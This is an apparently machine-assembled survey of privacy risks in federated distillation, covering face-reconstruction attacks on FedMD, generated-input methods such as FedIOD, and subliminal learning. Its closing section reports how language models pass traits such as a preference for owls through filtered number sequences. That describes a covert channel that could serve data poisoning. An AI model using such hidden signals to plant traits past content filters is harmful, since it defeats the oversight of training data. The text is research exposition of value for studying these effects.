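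The server has no unmasked photo of Anna, but it has both models' outputs on thousands of public faces. If Anna has a beard or an unusual mouth, her client's model may give her a slightly higher score on public faces that share the feature. The server's model learned nothing about the lower half of her face, so it shouldn't do the same. Both models trained on the public data, so differences between their outputs should come mostly from the client's private photos.

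To turn outputs into pictures, the server trains an inversion network, which takes the two models' outputs on a public photo and tries to reproduce the photo. For this it uses only the ordinary public photos of people who are not targets. It then needs to work out what the two models' outputs would be on Anna's private photo. Takahashi and colleagues chose the outputs that maximise

$$Q = p^{\text{client}}_j + p^{\text{server}}_j + \alpha\, H(p^{\text{server}}),$$

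where $p_j$ is the probability each model gives to person $j$, and the entropy $H$ is larger when the server's model is less certain. The solution is simple. The client's model gives Anna a probability of 1, and the server's model gives her $e^{1/\alpha}$ times the probability of each other person. With their setting, $\alpha = 5$, and 1,000 people, the server's model gives Anna 0.12% and everyone else 0.10%. The inversion network therefore has to draw a face that the client's model recognises with certainty and the server's model barely recognises at all.

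The server can also improve the reconstruction with what Takahashi and colleagues call a prior. It trains an image-editing model on the public photos and uses it to remove the mask from Anna's public photos, age her face or sharpen a blurred image. It then pulls the reconstruction towards the edited picture. With ten clients, the server makes one reconstruction of Anna from each client's outputs and keeps the one that is least like the others and has little noise. Reconstructions from clients without photos of Anna tend to look alike, so the one it keeps also suggests which client has her photos.

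### How well the attack worked

Takahashi and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if it was more similar to the average of the target's private photos than to the average of any other target's photos or to any average public image. They measured similarity with SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical images. Guessing would succeed less than once in 200 tries.

They also attacked two relatives of FedMD. DS-FL uses public data without labels, while FedGEMS adds a larger server model that learns from the clients and sends its own outputs back. For comparison, they ran gradient inversion against federated averaging. All the results below are for ten clients:

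| System under attack | FaceScrub (blurred) | LAG (young) | LFW (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| FedMD, attack without the prior | 70.0% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| FedGEMS | 20.0% | 26.5% | 71.5% |
| DS-FL | 62.5% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Federated averaging, gradient inversion | 95.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |

An older attack, which used only the client's outputs and trained its inversion network on all the public photos, succeeded on FedMD in at most 10% of cases. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that FedGEMS leaks less because its clients keep training on labelled public data, which dilutes the effect of the private photos.

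The second row of the table is the best evidence that the outputs leak private information, because the prior comes entirely from public photos. On average, the edited public photos had an SSIM of 0.92 with the private images on LFW, 0.86 on FaceScrub and 0.48 on LAG, while the attack's reconstructions, at the settings used for the table, scored 0.48, 0.56 and 0.36. By this measure, the server would have got a closer likeness by editing the public photo and ignoring the client's outputs. When Takahashi and colleagues gave the prior its greatest weight, the attack on FedMD succeeded for every person in LFW, but most of that success probably came from the edited photos. Without the prior, the server still produced a picture closest to the right person in at least 65% of cases, far better than chance.

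Paired-logits inversion also seems to depend less on the gap in confidence than its name implies. When Takahashi and colleagues left out the prior and used only the client's logits, the attack still succeeded for 55.5% of people on FaceScrub, 57.0% on LAG and 71.5% on LFW. Adding the server's logits raised these rates by 5 to 14.5 points. Much of the improvement over the older attack may therefore come from training a separate inversion network for each client, only on photos in the same style as the private ones.

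A successful reconstruction is a typical picture of a class rather than a copy of a private photo, which Takahashi and colleagues list as a limitation. In face recognition, each class is a person, so a typical picture is a portrait of that person and the leak is serious. If the class were "pneumonia", a typical picture would blend many patients' X-rays and reveal little about any one of them, unless the client had only one or two patients with the disease.

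The experiments also used small images, 64 by 64 pixels, and the same simple network for the clients and the server, with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. FedMD is designed to let parties use different networks, and the attack doesn't require the server to know the client's architecture, but these tests don't show how well the attack works when the networks differ, or whether deeper networks would leak more or less.

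Gradient inversion against federated averaging did better on all three datasets, without any public photos, although the attacker had to know how many people each client had photos of. That supports the claim that sharing outputs is safer than sharing gradients. *Breaching FedMD* also proves that a network's output on a private record can't contain more information about the record than the gradient does. The gradient of the last layer reveals that layer's input, by the division described in the previous section, and the output is computed from that input. This proof is less helpful because a FedMD client never sends its outputs on private records.

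### Defences

Takahashi and colleagues tested no defences, but they named differential privacy and homomorphic encryption for future work. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without reading them. Like secure aggregation, it could hide each client's logits and still produce the average that FedMD needs. This would disrupt the attack, which trains an inversion network for each client and compares the results, but it might not stop it. If only one of ten clients has photos of Anna, her private photos still affect the average score for her, at a tenth of the strength. A server could try to invert the average, and adding noise may be the only way to limit how much it learns.

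Some evidence suggests that sending less detailed outputs helps protect private data. *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023) tested attacks on a related system and found that images reconstructed from hard labels were less accurate than those from soft labels. It recommends hard labels for sensitive data such as genomes, but warns that an attacker could still infer a client's mix of labels. In *Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues describe another attack that reconstructs private data from logits, and propose a defence.

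The parties could also choose public data that help the attacker less. When Takahashi and colleagues moved 300 people from the public group to the private one, the attack's success rate on LAG fell from 63.5% to 47.4%. On the other two datasets it fell by less than 6 points. The move also increased the number of targets from 200 to 500, so the effect of the smaller public dataset alone is unclear.

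### When the inputs are unrelated or random

The attack relies heavily on public data that resemble the private data. The inversion network has to train on faces to reconstruct faces. The server also needs labelled public data that include the targets, so that its own model has learned something about them and can be compared with the client's. Meeting both requirements is demanding but plausible. For example, a company might hold recent photos of people whose childhood photos are public.

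Li and Wang's own experiments had no public pictures of the private classes. Either the public data were digits and the private data letters, or the two came from photo datasets with different classes. A server there would have had no such pictures to edit, and its own model would have learned nothing about the private classes. DS-FL, whose public data have no labels, gives some idea of how much this matters. The attack's success rate against DS-FL was about 15% on LAG and LFW but 62.5% on FaceScrub, so removing the labels is not reliable protection.

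The attack in its present form should fail on random inputs. An inversion network trained on noise images learns to produce noise, and the server would have no labelled images to train a comparison model on. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about unrelated public data in general, but they also found that a server can still use such data to copy a client's model.

A working copy of the client's network would bring back some of the danger, because the server would know the copy's weights and could run it on any picture, including faces from its own collection. The server could then use MI-FACE, an older method that starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until the model classifies it as the target with high confidence. Takahashi and colleagues ruled out MI-FACE because it needs the gradient of the model's output with respect to the picture, which a FedMD server can't compute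 for the client's network but could compute for a copy. They didn't test this combined attack, and its success would depend on how accurate the copy is.

How well random inputs protect private images therefore depends on how much a model can learn from those inputs. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a student learned much less from noise than from real or generated images, so a server trying to copy a client would probably have done badly too. In Fenoglio and colleagues' experiments, however, logits on random inputs produced a more accurate model than FedMD did with public inputs, which suggests that a server in that system could obtain a better copy. Any change that helps a student learn from the outputs is likely to help a server copy a client as well, unless it also hides which client the outputs came from.

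## FedIOD: generating the inputs on which models teach one another

Clients without suitable public data can use generated inputs instead. Of the 51 recent systems that Freire and colleagues reviewed, 43% use inputs made by a generative model, 27% use other synthetic inputs, such as altered or condensed data, and only 20% use a public dataset. *Federated Learning via Input-Output Collaborative Distillation* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FedIOD, which generates its inputs. Its clients never upload their weights, but they do upload more than their models' outputs, and some of this extra information may reveal private data.

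### Looking for images the student hasn't mastered

In FedIOD, each client first trains a classifier of its own design to completion on its private records, then freezes it. The server then uses the frozen classifiers as teachers while it trains a student network, which becomes the final model, and a generator, which turns 100 random numbers into a small colour image. The clients' classifiers learn nothing from each other, because knowledge passes only from clients to server.

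The generator's loss has four terms. One rewards realistic images. Each client keeps a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the client's private images from generated ones, and the loss falls when the discriminators classify generated images as real. A generator and discriminator trained against each other are called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second term rewards images that each client's classifier confidently assigns to one class, because Gong and colleagues assume that ambiguous images transfer knowledge less efficiently.

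The third term rewards images on which the clients disagree, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_1,\dots,q_K) = H(\bar q) - \sum_k \pi_k H(q_k)$$

Here $q_k$ is client $k$'s vector of class probabilities, $\pi_k$ is its share of all records, $\bar q$ is the average of the vectors weighted by $\pi_k$, and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one class has probability 1. For example, take two equally large clients that classify images as cat or dog. If both give cat a probability of 1, or both give each class 0.5, the divergence is 0. If one gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the divergence reaches its maximum, about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the generator toward images that bring out what each client has learned and the others haven't.

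On such an image at least one of the clients is usually wrong, so the server has to decide how much to trust each of them. FedIOD gives client $k$ a separate weight for each class $c$ and image $x$:

$$\hat\pi_k^c(x) = \frac{n_k^c}{\sum_j n_j^c}\cdot \frac{D_k(x)}{\text{average of } D_k \text{ on client } k\text{'s own images}}$$

Here $n_k^c$ is the number of records of class $c$ that client $k$ holds, and $D_k$ is the output of its discriminator. The server rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each class. If one client holds 900 cat photos and another holds 100, and their discriminator terms are equal, the first gets a weight of 0.9 for "cat" and the second gets 0.1. If their cat logits are 4 and −1, the weighted average is 3.5, while a plain average would be 1.5.

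The fourth term is the squared difference between the student's logits and this weighted combination. The student trains to reduce the difference and the generator trains to increase it, so the generator keeps producing images on which the student's outputs still differ from the clients'.

### What the clients send

At each step the server sends the clients a batch of generated images, and the clients run their classifiers and discriminators on them. They return the logits and discriminator scores, but to train the generator the server also needs to know how each client's outputs would change if each pixel changed. The server doesn't have the clients' networks, so each client has to compute the gradient with respect to the image and send that too. For a CIFAR-10 image the gradient has 3,072 numbers, compared with ten logits. In Gong and colleagues' tests, FedIOD still needed no more traffic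 than federated averaging to reach a given performance.

These gradients undo part of the protection that comes from sending only outputs. A FedMD server can't run the MI-FACE attack because it lacks the gradient with respect to the image, but a FedIOD client sends such gradients at every step, for images the server chose. The discriminator's gradient also shows which changes would make an image look more like the client's private data. The server therefore sees more than a black-box attacker, who sees only a model's outputs, although Gong and colleagues describe FedIOD as exposed only to black-box attacks. They didn't test whether a server could use the gradients to reconstruct typical private images.

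Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients may raise security concerns. Clients can clip them and add Gaussian noise, which gives differential privacy with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. For the model outputs, they use PATE, a method of adding noise that a later section describes. They don't mention the class counts $n_k^c$ in their privacy analysis, though these counts show the mix of labels that a hospital or shop may want to hide. Secure aggregation could give each client the total for each class without revealing any other client's counts. But the rescaled weights could still reveal a client's share of each class if the server sees them.

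### Accuracy with and without noise

Gong and colleagues divided photos from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 20 clients. They controlled how uneven the division was with a parameter, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the clients' mixes of classes differ moderately, and at 0.1 they differ a lot. Every client used the same small network. The table gives the accuracy of the final model in percent, with the average client's accuracy when training alone for comparison:

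| | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=1$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.1$ | CIFAR-100, $\alpha=1$ | CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client training alone | 65.3 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 17.0 |
| Federated averaging | 78.6 | 68.4 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| FedDF | 80.7 | 71.4 | 47.4 | 39.3 |
| FedMD | 80.4 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 38.9 |
| FedIOD | 82.8 | 70.1 | 45.4 | 41.9 |

FedIOD used no public data and came first in two of the four settings, though by small margins. FedMD beat federated averaging in all four, but Fenoglio and colleagues found FedMD far behind federated averaging, so rankings of these systems depend heavily on the details of the test.

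Gong and colleagues added FedIOD's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$. The per-class weights helped most, raising accuracy from 59.9% with ordinary weighting to 65.9%, but they require knowing how many records of each class the clients hold. Matching logits instead of probabilities at temperature 1 added 2.6 points, and rewarding disagreement added about one more.

The noise reduced accuracy much more than any of these parts improved it. The next table is for CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$. FedKD, an earlier system from the same group, distils on public images.

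| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | FedIOD with noise | FedKD with noise | FedIOD without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 44.5% | 45.6% | 74.3% |
| 6.0 | 59.0% | 56.1% | 80.0% |
| 7.7 | 62.1% | 61.8% | 82.0% |
| 10.0 | 73.6% | 70.9% | 82.7% |

Accuracy without noise also changes from row to row, probably because a smaller budget allows less training and Gong and colleagues trained the noiseless versions for equally long. In the same setting, a client training alone averaged 65.3%, so at budgets of 7.7 and below the clients would have done better not to cooperate. At $\varepsilon = 10$, FedIOD beat the lone client by 8 points, but with that budget one record can make a result 22,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee gives very little protection. Generated inputs don't seem to cause the accuracy loss, since FedKD lost about as much with public images.

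FedIOD did better on medical images, where Gong and colleagues tested it without noise. Ten clients trained a model to mark tumours in brain scans from 170 patients, which were sorted by tumour size before being split among the clients. The Dice score measures how well the marked area overlaps the true one, with 100 for a perfect match. FedIOD scored 75.4, compared with 70.7 for federated averaging and 65.0 for clients training alone. It also scored slightly higher than a model trained on all the scans together, which reached 74.9. In another experiment, three clients held tissue images from different sources and organs and had to mark cell nuclei. FedIOD's average score was 79.3, compared with 63.4 for federated averaging. In the medical experiments, though, the generator started from label images, such as outlines of nuclei, instead of random numbers. A hospital network would need a source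 of realistic outlines, and if they came from patients, they would be private data too.

### Other ways to make the inputs

Training a generator against the clients' models is the most common approach. FedGen, which Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021) introduced in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, generates the input to a network's last part instead of whole images. The clients' networks have two parts, a feature extractor that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a predictor that turns those numbers into class scores. The server's generator takes a class label and some random numbers, and produces features that the clients' predictors, averaged together, assign to that class:

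$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\; z \sim G_w(z|y)}\left[\ell\Big(\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g(z;\theta_k^p)\Big),\, y\Big)\right]$$

In this formula, $g(z;\theta_k^p)$ is client $k$'s logits for the features $z$, $\sigma$ is the softmax and $\ell$ is the training loss. The server sends the generator to the clients, which train on the generated features as well as their own records. A client with few photos of trucks can then train on truck features that reflect what the other clients learned. In a toy problem with three clients, this raised one client's accuracy from 81.2% to 98.4%, while weight averaging gave 93.2%. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, FedGen did better than federated averaging at $\alpha = 1$ and slightly worse at $\alpha = 0.1$.

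DFRD (2023) also trains a generator on the server against models that clients upload. FedZKT (2021) also keeps the generator on the server, so weak devices only have to train on their own data, and the devices can use different architectures.

Inversion needs no generator. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them until a trained network responds as it did to its training data. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which stores the mean and spread of each layer's signals during training. Fang, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, use a common form of the inversion loss. Apart from the weights on its terms, it is

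$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x), c) + \sum_l \Big(\|\mu_l(x) - \mu_l^{\mathrm{BN}}\| + \|\sigma_l(x) - \sigma_l^{\mathrm{BN}}\|\Big) - \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big).$$

The first term makes the teacher classify the image as $c$. The second compares the mean $\mu_l$ and spread $\sigma_l$ of the signals in each layer $l$ with the stored values, so that the batch of images resembles the training data statistically. The third favours images on which student and teacher disagree, as FedIOD's fourth term does. The search takes thousands of steps per batch. Fang and colleagues sped it up 10 to 100 times by reusing features that many images share, such as fur. Even so, only one of the 51 systems that Freire and colleagues reviewed uses inversion.

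Diffusion models learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. They usually produce more realistic images than GANs and are more stable to train, but each image takes longer to generate. Three of the 51 systems use them, all from 2024. One reached its target accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 57–71% fewer rounds, though round counts don't measure how much data clients sent in each round.

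Xiao and Liu (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Federated Distillation with Domain-Aware Proxy*, had GPT-3.5-turbo write the proxy texts, product reviews on which five clients exchanged predictions. The clients' own reviews covered different products, and their language models also differed. On reviews of products no client had seen, the server's model had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 82.9 with real proxy reviews and 80.6 with generated ones. The paper labels the second result "without proxy data", but the prompts included sample reviews and a vocabulary taken from real ones. Without the vocabulary, the score fell to 77.7.

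Each client can also condense its own data into a small synthetic dataset and send it to the server once. *Federated Learning via Decentralized Dataset Distillation in Resource-Constrained Edge Environments* (2022) introduced FedD3, in which the server trains directly on these datasets. Its accuracy hardly fell even when each client held only one class, a setting where federated averaging barely converged.

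FedSD2C applies the same idea to larger images. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2024), who describe it in *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication*, start by giving every client an autoencoder, a ready-made pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Each client then takes these steps:

1. It uses its own trained classifier to choose the most informative crops from its private photos.
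2. It alters the crops with a Fourier transform, which splits an image into an amplitude part, carrying mostly low-level detail, and a phase part, carrying mostly shapes. It blends the amplitude with that of another image or with noise and leaves the phase alone.
3. It compresses the altered crops, then adjusts the codes until its classifier's internal features for the rebuilt images match those for the original crops.
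4. It sends the server the codes and its classifier's soft labels for the rebuilt images.

On Tiny ImageNet with very uneven data, a ResNet-18 trained with FedSD2C reached 26.8% accuracy, compared with 10.3% for the best competing one-shot method and 62.0% for the same network trained on pooled data. In the competing methods, such as DENSE, clients upload their models once and the server trains a generator against them. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods lose information twice, first when a model is trained on the data and again when images are generated from the model.

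### "Data-free" methods that still send weights

Researchers call many of these systems data-free, which means only that they need no public dataset. A data-free method can still have every client upload its full weights. The server then has everything it needs for the gradient inversion attacks described earlier, even if the method also uses a generator or a distillation step.

| System | Source of the inputs | What each client uploads |
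|---|---|---|
| FedIOD | Generator on the server | Logits, discriminator scores and gradients for the generated images; the weighting also uses class counts |
| FedGen | Feature generator on the server | Weights and class counts, every round |
| FedKF | Generator on each client | Weights, every round |
| DENSE | Generator on the server | Weights, once |
| Inversion on the server | Search against the client's network | Weights, including stored statistics |
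| FedSD2C | Condensed private images | Codes and soft labels, once |

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2023) introduced FedKF in *Handling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Fusion*. They call a scheme privacy-preserving if clients send their model weights but share nothing else about their data, as in federated averaging. FedKF meets this definition, but FedGen does not, because its clients also report how many records of each class they used. The definition doesn't account for what the weights themselves reveal.

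Inversion depends on weights more than the other methods do, because the server has to trace each pixel's effect through every layer and know each layer's stored statistics. Those statistics also summarize the private data, so a client that sent them but withheld its weights could still expose its records. If a hospital trained on scans of a single patient, for example, the statistics would describe that patient's scans.

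Zhu, Hong and Zhou propose a version of FedGen in which clients upload only the predictor and keep the feature extractor private. If the predictor is a single linear layer, averaging the clients' logits gives the same result as using one layer with the clients' average weights. The server would then need only that average, so secure aggregation could hide each client's contribution. But the last layer's update alone can still expose the labels in a batch and, for a single record, the features that the private image produced.

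### How closely generated inputs resemble private data

Inputs that teach the student better are often closer to the private data, so using them may also reveal more of that data. FedIOD's realism term, for example, rewards the generator for making images that a client's discriminator classifies as private. Freire and colleagues warn that GANs can memorise private information unless their designers add safeguards.

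Gong and colleagues compared the generated and private images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is smaller when two sets of images have more similar statistics. On CIFAR-10, FedIOD's generated images had an average FID of 196 from the private ones. Images that the original gradient-matching attack recovered from federated averaging had an FID of 36. Gong and colleagues take this difference as evidence that FedIOD protects privacy far better than federated averaging.

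The comparison is uneven because it measures the result of an attack on federated averaging, but for FedIOD it measures images that the server makes anyway, without any attempt to extract private data from the logits or gradients. FID also compares whole sets of images, so a generator that copied one patient's scan among thousands of poor images could still have a high FID despite violating that patient's privacy. On medical images, Gong and colleagues present the clear nuclei in their generated tissue samples as a strength and report no FID. A privacy test would have been more useful there than on CIFAR-10, since patients have more to lose.

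A generator can learn what private records look like without access to them. To illustrate FedGen on a toy problem, Zhu, Hong and Zhou had its generator produce raw inputs, which were points on a plane. The generator had access only to the clients' models, each trained on a different part of the data, but its points gradually came to match the distribution of all the data. Images have far more dimensions and are much harder to match. But Zhu, Hong and Zhou still chose to generate features, partly because generating raw inputs might leak information about clients' data.

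FedSD2C poses a more direct risk because its clients send condensed versions of private photos. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sending the crops themselves could expose sensitive information, so clients alter the crops and compress them into codes. They argue that an attacker who intercepts the codes wouldn't know how to decode them. That may stop an outsider, but the server supplied the autoencoder and decodes every image as part of the method, so protection against a semi-honest server depends on how much the altered images hide. Zhang and colleagues also note that nobody had yet carried out membership inference or reconstruction attacks using only condensed data and labels, but this may just mean that few people had tried.

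Generators that never learn from clients' records or models avoid this risk. Random inputs, which Distributed Subliminal Learning uses, also avoid it. The clients' outputs on such inputs can still leak information.

### How thoroughly researchers have tested these systems

Few published studies establish how serious these risks are. Freire and colleagues found that 17 of the 51 studies discuss privacy in any depth, by stating their assumptions, describing an attacker or testing a defence. The other 34 mention it only in general terms. Of the 22 studies that generate their inputs, 8 discuss privacy in depth, a slightly higher share than among the rest. None of the 51 measured how often an attack succeeds both with and without the proposed defence.

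The experiments are also small. The median study has 10 clients, and only 5 studies have more than 50, although two-thirds target phones and other devices that might number in the thousands or millions. A third of the studies test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy to classify that even weak teachers do well. All 51 report better accuracy than federated averaging or similar methods. These results are hard to take at face value because FedGen was less accurate than federated averaging at $\alpha = 0.1$ on both datasets in Gong and colleagues' comparison.

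Outsiders would struggle to check most of these results. Only 22% of the studies release their code, and none releases its full set of synthetic inputs. Other researchers therefore can't test whether these inputs, which are supposed to be safe to share, contain traces of the private data.

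## The ghost-output experiment: learning a task from a teacher's outputs on noise

A student can learn from a client's outputs on random inputs only if those outputs contain some of what the client's model has learned. It is hard to see how they could, since random pixels don't look like a tumour or a handwritten 7.

A teacher's outputs on noise can carry knowledge because a network uses the same weights for every input. Training on handwritten digits changes those weights, which also changes the network's outputs on random pixels. In a simple enough model, a few outputs are enough to recover all the weights, as with the single unit that revealed a private record in an earlier section. A deep network has far more weights, and very different weights can produce the same outputs on a batch of noise. A student could therefore match its teacher on noise and still be unable to recognize digits.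 In small networks, whether the student learns to recognize them depends mostly on its starting weights.

### Three outputs that stand for nothing

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which appeared in Nature in 2026 after a 2025 preprint. They call the effect subliminal learning: a student picks up an ability or a tendency from teacher outputs that seem to have nothing to do with it. Their digit experiment has five steps:

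1. Make two identical copies of a network with random weights, one to be the teacher and one the student. Each has ten outputs for the digits and three ghost outputs, which stand for no class.
2. Train the teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs in the loss.
3. Run the teacher on images of random pixels and record its ghost outputs.
4. Train the student to give the same ghost outputs on the same noise.
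5. Test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

The student never trained on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, yet its accuracy on the test digits was well above the 10% expected from guessing. It matched the three ghost outputs through a softmax, which ignores any constant added to all its inputs, so it received only two independent numbers per image.

Three other groups have repeated the experiment with their own networks, in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

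| Experiment | Hidden layers | Ghost outputs | Student's digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitkana and Arora | Two of 256 units | 3 | 55% on average, 26–76% over 100 runs |
| Chauhan and Shah | Two of 512 units | 3 | 54% |
| Li and colleagues | One of 100 units | 20 | 75% |

Both kinds of output come from the same hidden layers. If $g(x)$ is the list of features that the hidden layers compute from an image $x$, the digit outputs $z$ and the ghost outputs $h$ are

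$$z(x) = W_z\, g(x), \qquad h(x) = W_h\, g(x).$$

Training the teacher on digits doesn't change the ghost weights $W_h$, because its loss doesn't include the ghost outputs. But training does change the features, and therefore the ghost outputs. The student has the same $W_h$, so it can match the new ghost outputs by changing its own features in a similar way.

The student's digit weights $W_z$ also stay at their random starting values. They work on the student's new features because the teacher started from the same digit weights and didn't move them far. Chauhan and Shah found that their teacher's digit weights changed by a total of about a third of their original size. When Chauhan and Shah gave the output layer fresh random weights, so that teacher and student no longer shared them, the student's accuracy fell from 64% to 9%. Li and colleagues confirmed that the learning takes place in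 the hidden layers. A student that could change only its hidden layers reached 73%, while one that could change only its ghost weights stayed at chance.

The experiment fails if the student and teacher start from different random weights. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to about 96% accuracy from different initial weights than its student's, and the student scored 9.5%.

### The shared-initialisation theorem

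Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why it helps for the student and teacher to start from the same initialization. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which compares ordinary and quantum networks, presents the core of the theorem. When the student's loss is squared error, the argument is as follows.

1. Teacher and student both have weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, where $L_T$ is its loss on its own task, such as reading digits.
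2. This step changes the teacher's outputs on every input. For a small step, the change on any chosen inputs is approximately $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight.
3. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so $J\Delta_T$ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to close the gap changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T$.
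4. To compare the two directions, multiply the steps together: $\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2$. A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step.
5. The teacher's step ran against the gradient of $L_T$, so the student's loss on the teacher's task changes by about $-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\|J\Delta_T\|^2$. To this approximation, the loss can't rise, and it falls whenever the teacher's step changed the outputs at all.

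None of this depends on the inputs having anything to do with the task.

A unit with two weights and no bias illustrates this. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights by (1, 2) and the noise input is (3, −1). The teacher's output on that input has changed by $3 - 2 = 1$. To raise its own output by the same amount, the student takes a step along the input, which at a learning rate of 0.1 is (0.3, −0.1). This moves its second weight the wrong way, but the step's dot product with the teacher's is still positive, at $0.3 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$. On the input (2, −1), the teacher's output hasn't changed, so the student doesn't move. If the noise values are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the wrong moves cancel out over many inputs, and the student's average step points in the same direction as the teacher's.

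The theorem needs strong assumptions. Both networks must start from the same weights, and therefore have the same architecture. The training steps must be small enough for the approximation in step 2 to hold, and the teacher takes only one, while a real teacher takes hundreds or more. The theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first step, not how much the student learns. If the outputs on the chosen inputs don't depend on what the teacher learned, then $J\Delta_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing.

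If the two networks start from different random weights, the argument fails at step 3. The gap between their outputs then comes largely from that difference, and closing it doesn't retrace the teacher's training. The theorem no longer guarantees transfer in this case, though transfer may still be possible.

### Why it still works after many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment in step 4 lasts through a full training run. At each training step, they compared the gradient the student was following, which came from the ghost outputs, with the gradient that would have improved its digit reading. The two were at least slightly aligned on 78% of steps, but the cosine of the angle between them averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular.

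To test whether such a small alignment mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed from each update the part that pointed towards better digit reading. The student matched the ghost outputs just as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, so this alignment caused the learning in this experiment. Small pushes in a consistent direction add up over a training run, whereas the much larger sideways movements have little effect on digit reading.

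Li and colleagues explain where the push comes from. They work out how a step taken to match the ghost outputs on a noise image $x_u$ changes the digit outputs on a real digit $x_o$. If teacher and student share a start and the teacher took one step on that digit, the change is approximately

$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla_z \ell_T(x_o), \qquad M = W_z\, K_g(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^\top.$$

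Here $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the two learning rates, and $\ell_T$ is the teacher's loss on the digit. The kernel $K_g$ measures how much the hidden weights that affect the features of the noise image also affect those of the digit. $MM^\top$ is the matrix equivalent of a square, so it can weaken or distort the correction towards the right answer but can't reverse it. The theorem contains the same square, but this version gives the change in the student's answers instead of its weights.

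The formula also suggests that more ghost outputs should help, because $W_h$ limits how many directions of change can get through. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply as the number of ghost outputs increased from 1 to 10, then levelled off at about 83%. With a wider network, Chauhan and Shah reached about 93% when the number of ghost outputs was around half the width of the last hidden layer.

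Noise worked better as an input than real digits. Li and colleagues argue that random pixels activate the hidden layers in many directions, while digits activate them in only a few. Digits with shuffled pixels did worse than ordinary digits, and a single constant image failed. These tests used one small, fully connected network. Lin and colleagues found that noise worked badly for distilling photo classifiers, so the advantage may not carry over to other networks.

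When the teacher takes many steps, the squared term is only one of three. The other two come from the weights drifting during training and from the teacher's other training images. Li and colleagues treat these two as noise that averages out. They don't prove this, but over 1,500 steps the student's updates did keep a small positive component towards better digit reading, consistent with what Kitkana and Arora found.

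The transfer eventually stops if the teacher's weights drift too far from the shared start. Chauhan and Shah trained teachers at different learning rates. At 0.001, the teacher classified 96% of digits correctly and its student 50%. At 0.01, the teacher still got 95%, but its student was at chance. Zhang and Chen also found that training the teacher harder helped the student at first, since there was more to learn, and then hurt it. Federated clients that train for a long time between exchanges could run into the same problem.

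### Number sequences and language models

Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove references to owls and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy developed a preference for owls. The preference didn't pass between models built on different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

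Li and colleagues repeated this with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, compared with 3% for both the original model and a student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing number sequences, the student named the cat in 34% of answers.

Researchers disagree about how number sequences can carry a love of cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the preference passes through accidental structure in the weights, not through any meaning in the numbers. If it depended on meaning, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken the effect. When they added noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student,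 the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. On this view, the student needs the same accidental connections as the teacher to connect the numbers to the animal. That fits the digit experiment, where the ghost weights are random. But Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the noise test, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that such structure drives the effect in ordinary models.

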